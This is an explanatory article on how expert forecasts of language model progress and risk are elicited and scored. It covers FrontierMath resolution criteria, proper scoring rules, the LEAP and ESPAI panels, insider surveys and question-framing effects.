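# Expert forecasts of what language models can do and what risks they pose: how they are elicited, checked and used

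## What is an expert forecast of an AI system, and how is it scored?

An expert forecast of an AI system is a knowledgeable person's estimate of what the system will do or cause by a stated date, given as a probability or as a set of numbers with probabilities attached. Companies and governments use these forecasts when they decide how to release and regulate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

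In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, asked a panel of specialists to forecast the highest percentage accuracy that an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models to compare them. It consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take an expert mathematician hours or days. The research group Epoch AI built it and runs the tests.

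The question has a quantity (the best accuracy so far) and dates. It also has resolution criteria, the written rule that says which observation will settle the question and how. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule in full. The score that Epoch AI reports settles the question. If Epoch AI has published nothing credible, the institute decides the result itself, with advice from at least three outside specialists in testing models. Tier 4, a harder group of problems that Epoch AI was then adding, does not count. If the problems change in any other way, the institute pays for a new test on the April 2025 version. If models turn out to have trained on the problems, the institute may adjust the score or discard it.

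One of these cases arose within a year. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group fixed errors in 42% of the problems on 12 June 2026, correcting 123 in Tiers 1 to 3 and removing another five. Anyone who had already forecast a score for 2028 had the old set in mind. Without the clause about changed problems, nobody could say which set the forecast referred to.

Resolution rules can't anticipate every case, so the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has a long list of conventions for awkward ones. An event counts from the day it occurs, not the day the press reports it. The first published figure stands even if a statistical office later revises it, though the site's staff will step in if the figure is plainly wrong, as they did when a United Nations agency overstated a figure for Pakistan a thousandfold. The staff also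 leave some questions loose on purpose, because an important event can happen in ways nobody thought to list. But loose wording can make a question unusable, and Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about AI in school classrooms from their analysis after forecasters read it in opposing ways.

The last part is the form of the answer, which can itself affect what forecasters answer. For FrontierMath, the panelists gave quantile forecasts. They gave three scores for each date, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the true figure would fall below each one, respectively. For a yes-or-no event, such as an AI system helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given year, they gave a single probability. A forecaster can also name a year. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was when a model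 would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the whole procedure of getting a judgement from a person in a set form. People who test models also use the word to mean getting the best possible performance from a model with good prompts, tools and enough computing time. The FrontierMath question involves both. The institute elicits numbers from its panelists, and the score that settles the question depends partly on how Epoch AI sets up its tests, in which a model may write and run computer code and must stop after a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Below, "elicitation" always means the questioning of people.

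### Why ask, and about what

A test measures a model that already exists. When the institute wrote its question, the best FrontierMath result Epoch AI had recorded was 19%, from OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best result had reached 40.7% by the end of that year. A regulator who drafted a rule in the spring, to take effect the following winter, would have had only the lower figure. Near-term forecasts are meant to supply the missing information about future models. They look from a few months to about five years ahead, which is roughly the time in which a company plans its next models and a legislature writes and applies a law.

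Forecasters can be asked three kinds of question about language models that are easy to confuse. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a forecaster might estimate the score that the best model will reach on a virology exam. The forecaster might instead estimate what researchers call uplift, which here means how much more often novices with access to the model will complete a piece of laboratory work than novices without it. A third question is about harm, such as the probability that somebody uses a model to cause an outbreak that kills more than a certain number of people before 2030.

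A high answer to one of these questions does not imply a high answer to the next. A model can score very well on the exam and still be of little use to a novice who cannot hold a pipette steady, and real uplift leads to an outbreak only if somebody has the motive and the materials and nobody stops them. Different evidence also settles each question. A test score is usually available soon after a model's release, but an uplift figure requires a trial with a comparison group. If no outbreak happened, that would be little evidence of whether 1% or 5% had been the better estimate.

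### Scoring a probability

The usual score for probabilities comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now carries Brier's name is simple. Write the probability as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, write the outcome $y$ as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference:

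$$(p - y)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 30% scores $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$, and one who gave it 70% scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for uninformative forecasts.

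(Published scores come on two scales. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so that the 70% forecast above earns 0.18 and the worst possible score is 2. A reader who compares scores from two studies has to check which scale each one uses.)

Why square the difference? Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability $q$ and considers reporting some other number $p$. By the forecaster's own lights, the score to expect is

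$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so a forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

An unsquared difference does not have this property. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting honestly and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest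 forecaster could not "play".

The Brier score is one of several strictly proper rules, and the choice among them matters most for rare events. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it occurs. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores (with natural logarithms) are 4.6 and 6.9. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so choosing a rule also means deciding which mistakes matter.

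The argument above for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. If there is a large prize for coming first, they want to beat everybody else, and a bold forecast that is probably wrong may give them a better chance of that than an honest one. Murphy and colleagues, who pay prizes for accuracy, mention this exception in a footnote.

### Scoring a set of quantiles

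The FrontierMath answers were scores out of 100, so the Brier score does not apply to them directly. The institute instead uses the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, which multiplies the distance between the forecast and the outcome by a weight. For a quantile at level $q$, the weight is $q$ if the outcome is above the forecast and $1-q$ if it is below.

A forecaster might give 30%, 38% and 50% as the 25% quantile, median and 75% quantile for 1 January 2026. If the outcome is the 40.7% that Epoch AI recorded, it is 10.7 points above the 25% quantile, for a loss of $0.25 \times 10.7 = 2.68$. It is 2.7 points above the median, for a loss of $0.5 \times 2.7 = 1.35$, and 9.3 points below the 75% quantile, for a loss of $(1 - 0.75) \times 9.3 = 2.33$. The average loss is about 2.1.

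A second imaginary forecaster who answered 20%, 25% and 30%, which is confident and much too low, would have had a loss of about 7.0. A third who answered 5%, 38% and 90% would have had a loss of about 7.5, despite giving the same median as the first. The loss is high both for a range in the wrong place and for one too wide to be informative.

The unequal weights give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, as squaring does in the Brier score. For a 25% quantile, raising the forecast by one point adds 0.75 to the penalty if the outcome falls below it and subtracts 0.25 if the outcome falls above. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a one in four chance of falling below the forecast, which is the definition of a 25% quantile.

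### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can lack entirely.

Suppose three forecasters answer 200 yes-or-no questions, of which 60 turn out "yes". Anna knows only that about 30% of such questions turn out "yes", so she answers 30% to every one. Ben answers 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 do. Carla sorts the questions as Ben does but is overconfident, answering 100% where he answers 90% and 0% where he answers 10%.

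| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Carla | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In the table, each forecaster's average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, a formula that *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives for proper scores in general. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency, which here is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. Carla is miscalibrated, but her forecasts are far more informative than Anna's, which are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone who needs to know which of the 200 events to prepare for.

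Looking at calibration alone can hide a large loss of accuracy. Resin re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities given by image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. On a standard set of pictures with 100 categories, the adjustment cut miscalibration to less than a tenth of its earlier level, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and reduced the share of pictures labelled correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%. The method's inventors had reported only the calibration measure, on which it looked like a clear success.

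Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster who gives 30% to an event that then happens scores poorly on that question but may still be perfectly calibrated. Measuring calibration takes dozens of settled questions, and forecasters of AI have seldom had that many.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

These scores make it possible to choose forecasters by their record. A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters on the institute's panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Others qualified through their results on Good Judgment Open. Most questions in both were about geopolitics.

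A domain expert is chosen for knowledge of a subject, such as machine learning or virology, regardless of their forecasting record, and often has none. The panel behind the FrontierMath question, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes both domain experts and people chosen for their forecasting record, while the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is sent to published AI researchers.

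## Who is asked, and how much does the choice of panel matter?

The Forecasting Research Institute picked LEAP's members from lists of prominent people and sends the same panel a new survey about once a month. AI Impacts, the research group that runs ESPAI, instead invites everyone who has recently published at the leading AI conferences and uses the responses it receives.

### LEAP's standing panel

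The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Murphy and colleagues found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and economists through their work on AI and technology. For industry, they listed contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies, and for policy, research staff at organisations such as Brookings and RAND. They also invited people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and 172 people recommended by other invitees.

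A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, all in 2025. Of these, 119 were in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Most of the people on the lists did not take part.

| Field | Names on the lists | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
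| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

(The table sorts people by the list they came from, while the counts above go by their current employer. It covers 280 of the 339, presumably because it leaves out those who joined on a recommendation.)

The people who joined the panel differ from those who were invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, while the share of people with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that has long worried about AI, rose from 14% to 28%. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. They give extra weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented among the respondents until the weighted panel resembles the invitees in age, experience, education, employer and other traits.

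The typical forecast did not change after this reweighting, and the largest shift in any expert forecast was 0.38 standard deviations. That is reassuring about the share of Effective Altruists on the panel, but less so about the share of company staff, because reweighting a small group barely moves a median. If every company employee on the panel had given a higher answer than the median expert, doubling their weight from 8% to 16% would move the panel's median only from the 54th to the 60th percentile of everyone else's answers. Raking also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as thinking the subject is overblown and ignoring the invitation for that reason.

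Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half that and spend about twice as long. Their median time per survey was 90 minutes, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. These times are probably too low, since the clock stops whenever a respondent leaves the page, even to look something up. Besides its accuracy prizes, the institute rewards the best written reasons, whereas ESPAI has paid people the same regardless of how good their forecasts are.

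Participants in three surveys wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. These explanations often show why forecasters disagree. On FrontierMath, experts with high forecasts tended to argue that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new and had plenty of room to improve, while those with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was already over.

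A standing panel loses members over time. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. The second wave had answers from 277 experts, 58 of the panel's roughly 60 superforecasters, and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

Most of the public sample's roughly 1,400 members had already stuck with demanding, weeks-long studies for the institute, which then recruited additional older Republicans and people without a college education to fill gaps. Weighting makes the sample resemble the US population in age, income, party and other such traits, but its members are surely more used to forecasting than most Americans.

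### ESPAI's open invitation

ESPAI surveys far more people and requires less of each. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. Because the survey is sent to people who have published on AI, it includes many junior researchers whom governments would be unlikely to consult, and it excludes economists and policy specialists unless they also publish on AI.

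A survey with a 15% response rate could easily mislead if the other 85% think differently. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups of researchers they compared responded at similar rates. The first ESPAI round gave more cause for concern. Murphy and colleagues note that its respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that researchers like these were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive.

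These checks use facts that are on record for everybody, such as citations. It is harder to check whether people stayed away because of their views on the question itself. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online copy of a survey that Müller and Bostrom first published in 2014, describes an early attempt. One conference speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", which he thought ignored the failure of all work in AI. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three replied. All three expected human-level machine intelligence sooner than their group's average, the opposite of what one would expect if sceptics had stayed away, but three replies are too few to show much about the other non-respondents.

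Another approach is to keep the topic out of the invitation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, recruited from the same kind of list of conference authors. Invitees learned only that the survey was about AI, so those with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to open it. Only 6.2% took part, although 86% of those who started the survey completed it. Hiding the topic removes one source of bias, but people who dislike surveys or have no time are still unlikely to respond.

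A panel that isn't recruited from a list can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with ESPAI's researchers on a similar question, the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The researchers' median was 5%, while the audience's was in the 40–60% band before the event began. Differences in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI catastrophe and so was not a random sample of any population.

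ESPAI is also slow to publish. AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. LEAP's second survey closed in mid-September 2025, and its results appeared about eight weeks later, on 10 November. When a forecast about language models looks only a few years ahead, a delay as long as ESPAI's means that much of the forecast period has passed before readers see it.

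### How far the groups differ

All groups in LEAP answer the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps between them. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, and the rest showed no clear difference. The median expert thought that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public said 10%. Experts' median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 was 75%, and the public's was 50%.

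Careless answers don't seem to be the reason. The institute had earlier forecasts from 832 of its public respondents on topics such as the weather and share prices, and it used them to split the respondents into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. Neither half consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

Pew Research Center (2025) also found that AI experts were far more positive about AI than the US public, including about its effect on jobs, and that male experts were more optimistic than female experts. But Pew asked for opinions about AI's effects, and a person who dreads very fast progress can still expect it.

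Experts and superforecasters are closer together. Their forecasts showed no clear difference in 69% of cases, and superforecasters expected less progress in most of the others. One of the larger disagreements was over self-driving cars. The median expert thought they would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, the median superforecaster 8% and the public 12%. But superforecasters sometimes expected more progress than experts did. They thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25% and the public 15%.

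An expert's field seems to make little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where about 20 would be expected by chance. They found no sign that economists were more sceptical or engineers more optimistic, though the groups were small enough that modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

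The forecasts of AI company heads are much further from the experts'. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He later said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Elon Musk put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, predicting a system with all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years. The median LEAP expert, by contrast, still expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow between 2025 and the end of 2030, though by only 2% rather than the 6.8% that the recent trend implied.

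None of the leaders' statements came with resolution criteria, so Murphy and colleagues could only loosely compare them with the panel's forecasts. The closest match to the statements is a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts gave it 23% on average and the public, for once, gave slightly more, at 26%. Both groups were estimating what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world, which is not the same as the probability that it comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had described the result.

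### Disagreement between experts, and doubt within each one

Group medians can hide disagreement within a panel. A quarter of LEAP's experts thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of new drug sales in 2040, and another quarter thought they would bring in 10% or less.

Murphy and colleagues separate this kind of disagreement from the uncertainty that each expert admits to. They fit a probability distribution to each person's three quantiles, then pool the distributions with equal say for each person. The variance of the pool (the average squared distance from its mean) splits exactly in two:

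$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance of the experts' means}$$

Suppose there are only two experts, and the question is what percentage of working hours AI will assist in 2030. Maria thinks that 10% and 20% are equally likely. Her mean is 15, each possibility is 5 points away from it, and so her variance is 25. Tom thinks that 20% and 30% are equally likely, which gives him a mean of 25 and also a variance of 25. The average of their own variances is 25. Their means are each 5 points from the joint mean of 20, so the variance of the means is 25 as well. The total is 50, half of it from their own doubts and half from their disagreement. (Pooling the four possibilities, 10, 20, 20 and 30, gives 50 directly.)

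Across all the questions that let LEAP's experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts, almost the same split as for Maria and Tom. For the public, the shares were 37% and 63%, so individual uncertainty was smaller relative to disagreement than it was among the experts. The exact shares depend on the shape of the fitted distributions, because three quantiles don't determine the extremes.

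A government that consults one expert and relies on that person's range will therefore miss about half of the spread in expert opinion. Since the four fields' answers are so similar at the group level, most of the disagreement must be among people in the same field. Replacing one computer scientist with another will usually change the advice more than replacing a group of computer scientists with a group of economists.

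### Should insiders count for more?

The people who build the models are the hardest group to classify. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to US adults. One question was when AI would be able to match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults.

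These are percentages of people, so an employee who thought it slightly more likely than not counts the same as one who was certain. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, explains that the two surveys also differed in method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the results to match the population, while the 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Adults could choose "don't know", which 12–21% did depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%. None of this comes close to explaining the gap of about 50 points between staff and the public.

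The gap is just as wide when people think about their own jobs. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. Yet the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that staff and the public have similar views of how the labour market works but disagree about how capable AI will become.

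The case for trusting insiders is that they work with models months before release, and with far more of them than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents (models that carry out tasks largely on their own) were doing six hours of work at the company for every hour an employee worked. Among staff, 59% said that a task suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. An insider who has watched this happen for a year or two has evidence about the speed of change that a university economist lacks.

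The first objection to polling AI companies' staff is financial. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company by late November 2026, and a valuation like that depends on investors expecting a great deal from AI. One of LEAP's experts dismissed predictions from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". The financial interest is a good reason to discount what chief executives say in public, but a weaker reason to discount an internal poll, where no single answer can affect the share price.

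Selection is the more serious objection. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to a company founded on that belief, and people who stop believing it are more likely to leave. Those who stay also hear the same arguments. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article reporting that Amodei leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, and that his output has established "a constellation of beliefs". If so, the 1,334 answers contain much less information than 1,334 independent answers would.

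Insiders and the public agree about what AI can do today, which fits either view. If the insiders' advantage were mainly that they knew of stronger models, one might expect them to rate today's AI much higher than the public does. But their advantage could be that they have seen how quickly the models improve, which would affect only their forecasts. Asking people before they join a company and again a year later would help separate what they learned from what they already believed.

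LEAP doesn't settle the matter either. Its industry group gave much the same forecasts as the other experts, but only 20 of that group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A regulator who wants to use what insiders know would do better to ask for their reasons as well as their forecasts. If an engineer's forecast rests on a result from an unreleased model, an outside tester with access to the model can check that result, but a general feeling that progress is fast could come from seeing what the models do or from hearing what colleagues think.

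## How does the form of a question change the answer?

Rewording a question can change the answer more than asking a different panel. The clearest evidence comes from ESPAI, because AI Impacts writes several versions of its main questions and assigns them to researchers at random. The groups differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

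A forecaster can start from a year and give a probability ("how likely is it by 2030?") or start from a probability and give a year ("by what year is it 50% likely?"). In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gave half the researchers three fixed years and the other half three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). Each person kept the same format throughout the survey.

The fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers 17 years away, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. In principle the format shouldn't matter, since someone who thinks an event has an even chance of happening within 20 years can answer "20 years" when given the probability or "50%" when given the year.

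Those two figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers, and the fitting could have distorted the figures. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap in the raw answers. Researchers asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

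The effect also appears for narrower milestones, such as machines being able to fully take over a retail salesperson's job. Researchers asked for a probability for 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts, possibly because respondents without a settled view take the years on the form as a hint. A list that runs to 40 or 50 years may make a distant date look reasonable, while an empty box for a number of years doesn't suggest any date. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

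An official who asks experts "by what year?" should therefore expect an earlier date than one who asks "how likely by then?". Forecasts made at different times can be compared safely only if the question format stayed the same or the change is larger than the format could explain. The shift between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds is large enough, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the combined 2022 figure of 37. But ESPAI's fixed years usually start 10 years ahead, so the survey can't show how large the effect is for questions about next year's models.

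### All tasks or all occupations

A second ESPAI comparison produced a much larger gap. 1,714 researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another 774 forecast the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 round, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

These answers are hard to reconcile. Researchers put full automation of occupations 69 years after full automation of tasks. But a machine that can do every task can do all of a surgeon's tasks, and it is hard to see what else the job would require. Occupations should therefore be fully automated no later than tasks.

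Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ, but they list several differences between the questions. One is that only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap. On average, researchers gave a 35% chance that machines would manage all tasks within 20 years and a 12% chance that they would manage all occupations. If the missing instruction were the only cause, and a disruption always prevented automation, researchers would have to think a major disruption to science within 20 years was about 65% likely.

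Another possible explanation is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey has some evidence against this. Researchers in the occupations group named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and they named computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 times), followed by jobs in science (77).

The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, the occupations group had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. The tasks group had no such hard cases in mind. Some researchers may also have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although both definitions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

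Adamczewski's reanalysis gives some evidence that people understood the occupations question in different ways. Their forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while forecasts on the tasks question did not split this way. A real disagreement about AI could also produce two clusters, but it would probably have split the answers to the tasks question too.

Anyone who quotes a single ESPAI date has to choose between these versions. Adamczewski found that people had reported the tasks date far more widely, and he proposed combining the two, which gives 2073. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a careful review of the field, makes the gap harder to understand. It cites the gap as a framing effect but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower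 bar than every task, so a long gap would be unsurprising under that definition.

Some rewordings make little difference. Grace and colleagues also used three versions of a question about whether AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Between 41% and 51% of researchers gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. The 51% came from a version that counted only disasters caused by humans losing control of AI. The version that counted every way AI could cause such a disaster should have drawn higher answers, but its share was 47%. That four-point difference could easily be chance.

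### Probabilities or quantiles

The writer of a question about a number, such as a benchmark score, can divide the possible values into ranges and ask for the probability of each, or ask for quantiles, as LEAP does. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues collected answers to 36 questions in both forms from 1,147 people recruited online.

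One question was about the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian ruble on 31 May 2024. In the probability form, respondents divided 100 points among five ranges: below 80 rubles, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. In the quantile form, they gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for the rate.

Each person answered some of the questions in one form in the first survey and in the other form in the fifth. Asking for quantiles identified good forecasters better than asking for probabilities did. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys for quantiles and 17% for probabilities.

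Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest a reason. When the outcome falls in an unexpected range, only people who had put extreme probabilities on it get a perfect score, and most of them are poor forecasters who got lucky. When it falls where most people expected, the scores are too close together to separate good forecasters from average ones.

People make more mistakes with quantiles. The five numbers have to rise, because the rate can't have a 25% chance of being below 80 and only a 5% chance of being below 90. Some respondents entered them in falling order. Others gave numbers that rose and then fell, like a bell curve, perhaps because they thought each box was for a probability. A web form can reject answers in an impossible order, but a respondent who has misunderstood the question may then rearrange the numbers until the form accepts them.

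These respondents were members of the public, and specialists may make fewer such mistakes. The study shows that quantiles measure a person's skill more consistently, but not that they produce better forecasts. Quantiles have another advantage for a fast-moving subject. Someone who writes ranges has to decide in advance which values to separate, and a top range of "40% or more" would hide the disagreement between forecasters who expect a benchmark score of 45% and those who expect 90%.

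### The starting figure

Many questions include the current value of the quantity being forecast. When LEAP's panelists forecast what share of US working hours AI would assist in 2030, the question gave the current share as 2%. That figure came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%.

The median expert forecast of 18% is nine times the 2% shown on the form, but only about four times the revised figure of 4.1%. It is hard to know what the experts would have said if they had seen the revised figure. Someone who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would have said 37%. Someone who expected an increase of 16 percentage points would have said 20%, and someone who thought directly about offices in 2030 might still have said 18%. LEAP showed everybody the same figure, so there is no way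 to tell from the answers which kind of reasoning was common.

Revisions also make such a forecast harder to check. If the 2030 figure is calculated with the method that doubled the 2024 estimate, a forecast made on the old scale could look too low for reasons unrelated to AI. Question writers can avoid this by naming the method as well as the source. They can also learn how much the starting figure affects the answers by showing different figures to randomly chosen groups of panelists.

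A list of options can influence answers in a similar way. LEAP also asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would pick each of three scenarios at the end of 2030: slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this is a lot of progress for the lowest option and could lead respondents to expect more than they otherwise would.

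One of LEAP's authors replied that the question was about which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critic answered that nobody can measure the bias with only one version of the question, which seems right. The LEAP author's reply also shows why it would be hard to leave the present out. Panelists who disagree about what AI can do now will give different forecasts even if they expect the same amount of change.

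### Very small probabilities

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of global disasters. Members of the public who gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples of unlikely events such as a lightning strike, and their median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

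The format and the examples changed at the same time. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one reader attributed the difference in answers to the format, because people mostly see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and mostly see "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. Another thought the rare examples mattered more and proposed an experiment in which one group would answer in percentages next to rare examples, such as a death by lightning (0.0003%), and another would answer in odds next to common ones, such as rolling a five (1 in 6).

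An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A reader pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If a change of format moved experts' estimates by a factor of only a thousand, a 2% risk would become 1 in 50,000, and a government would probably treat the two figures very differently.

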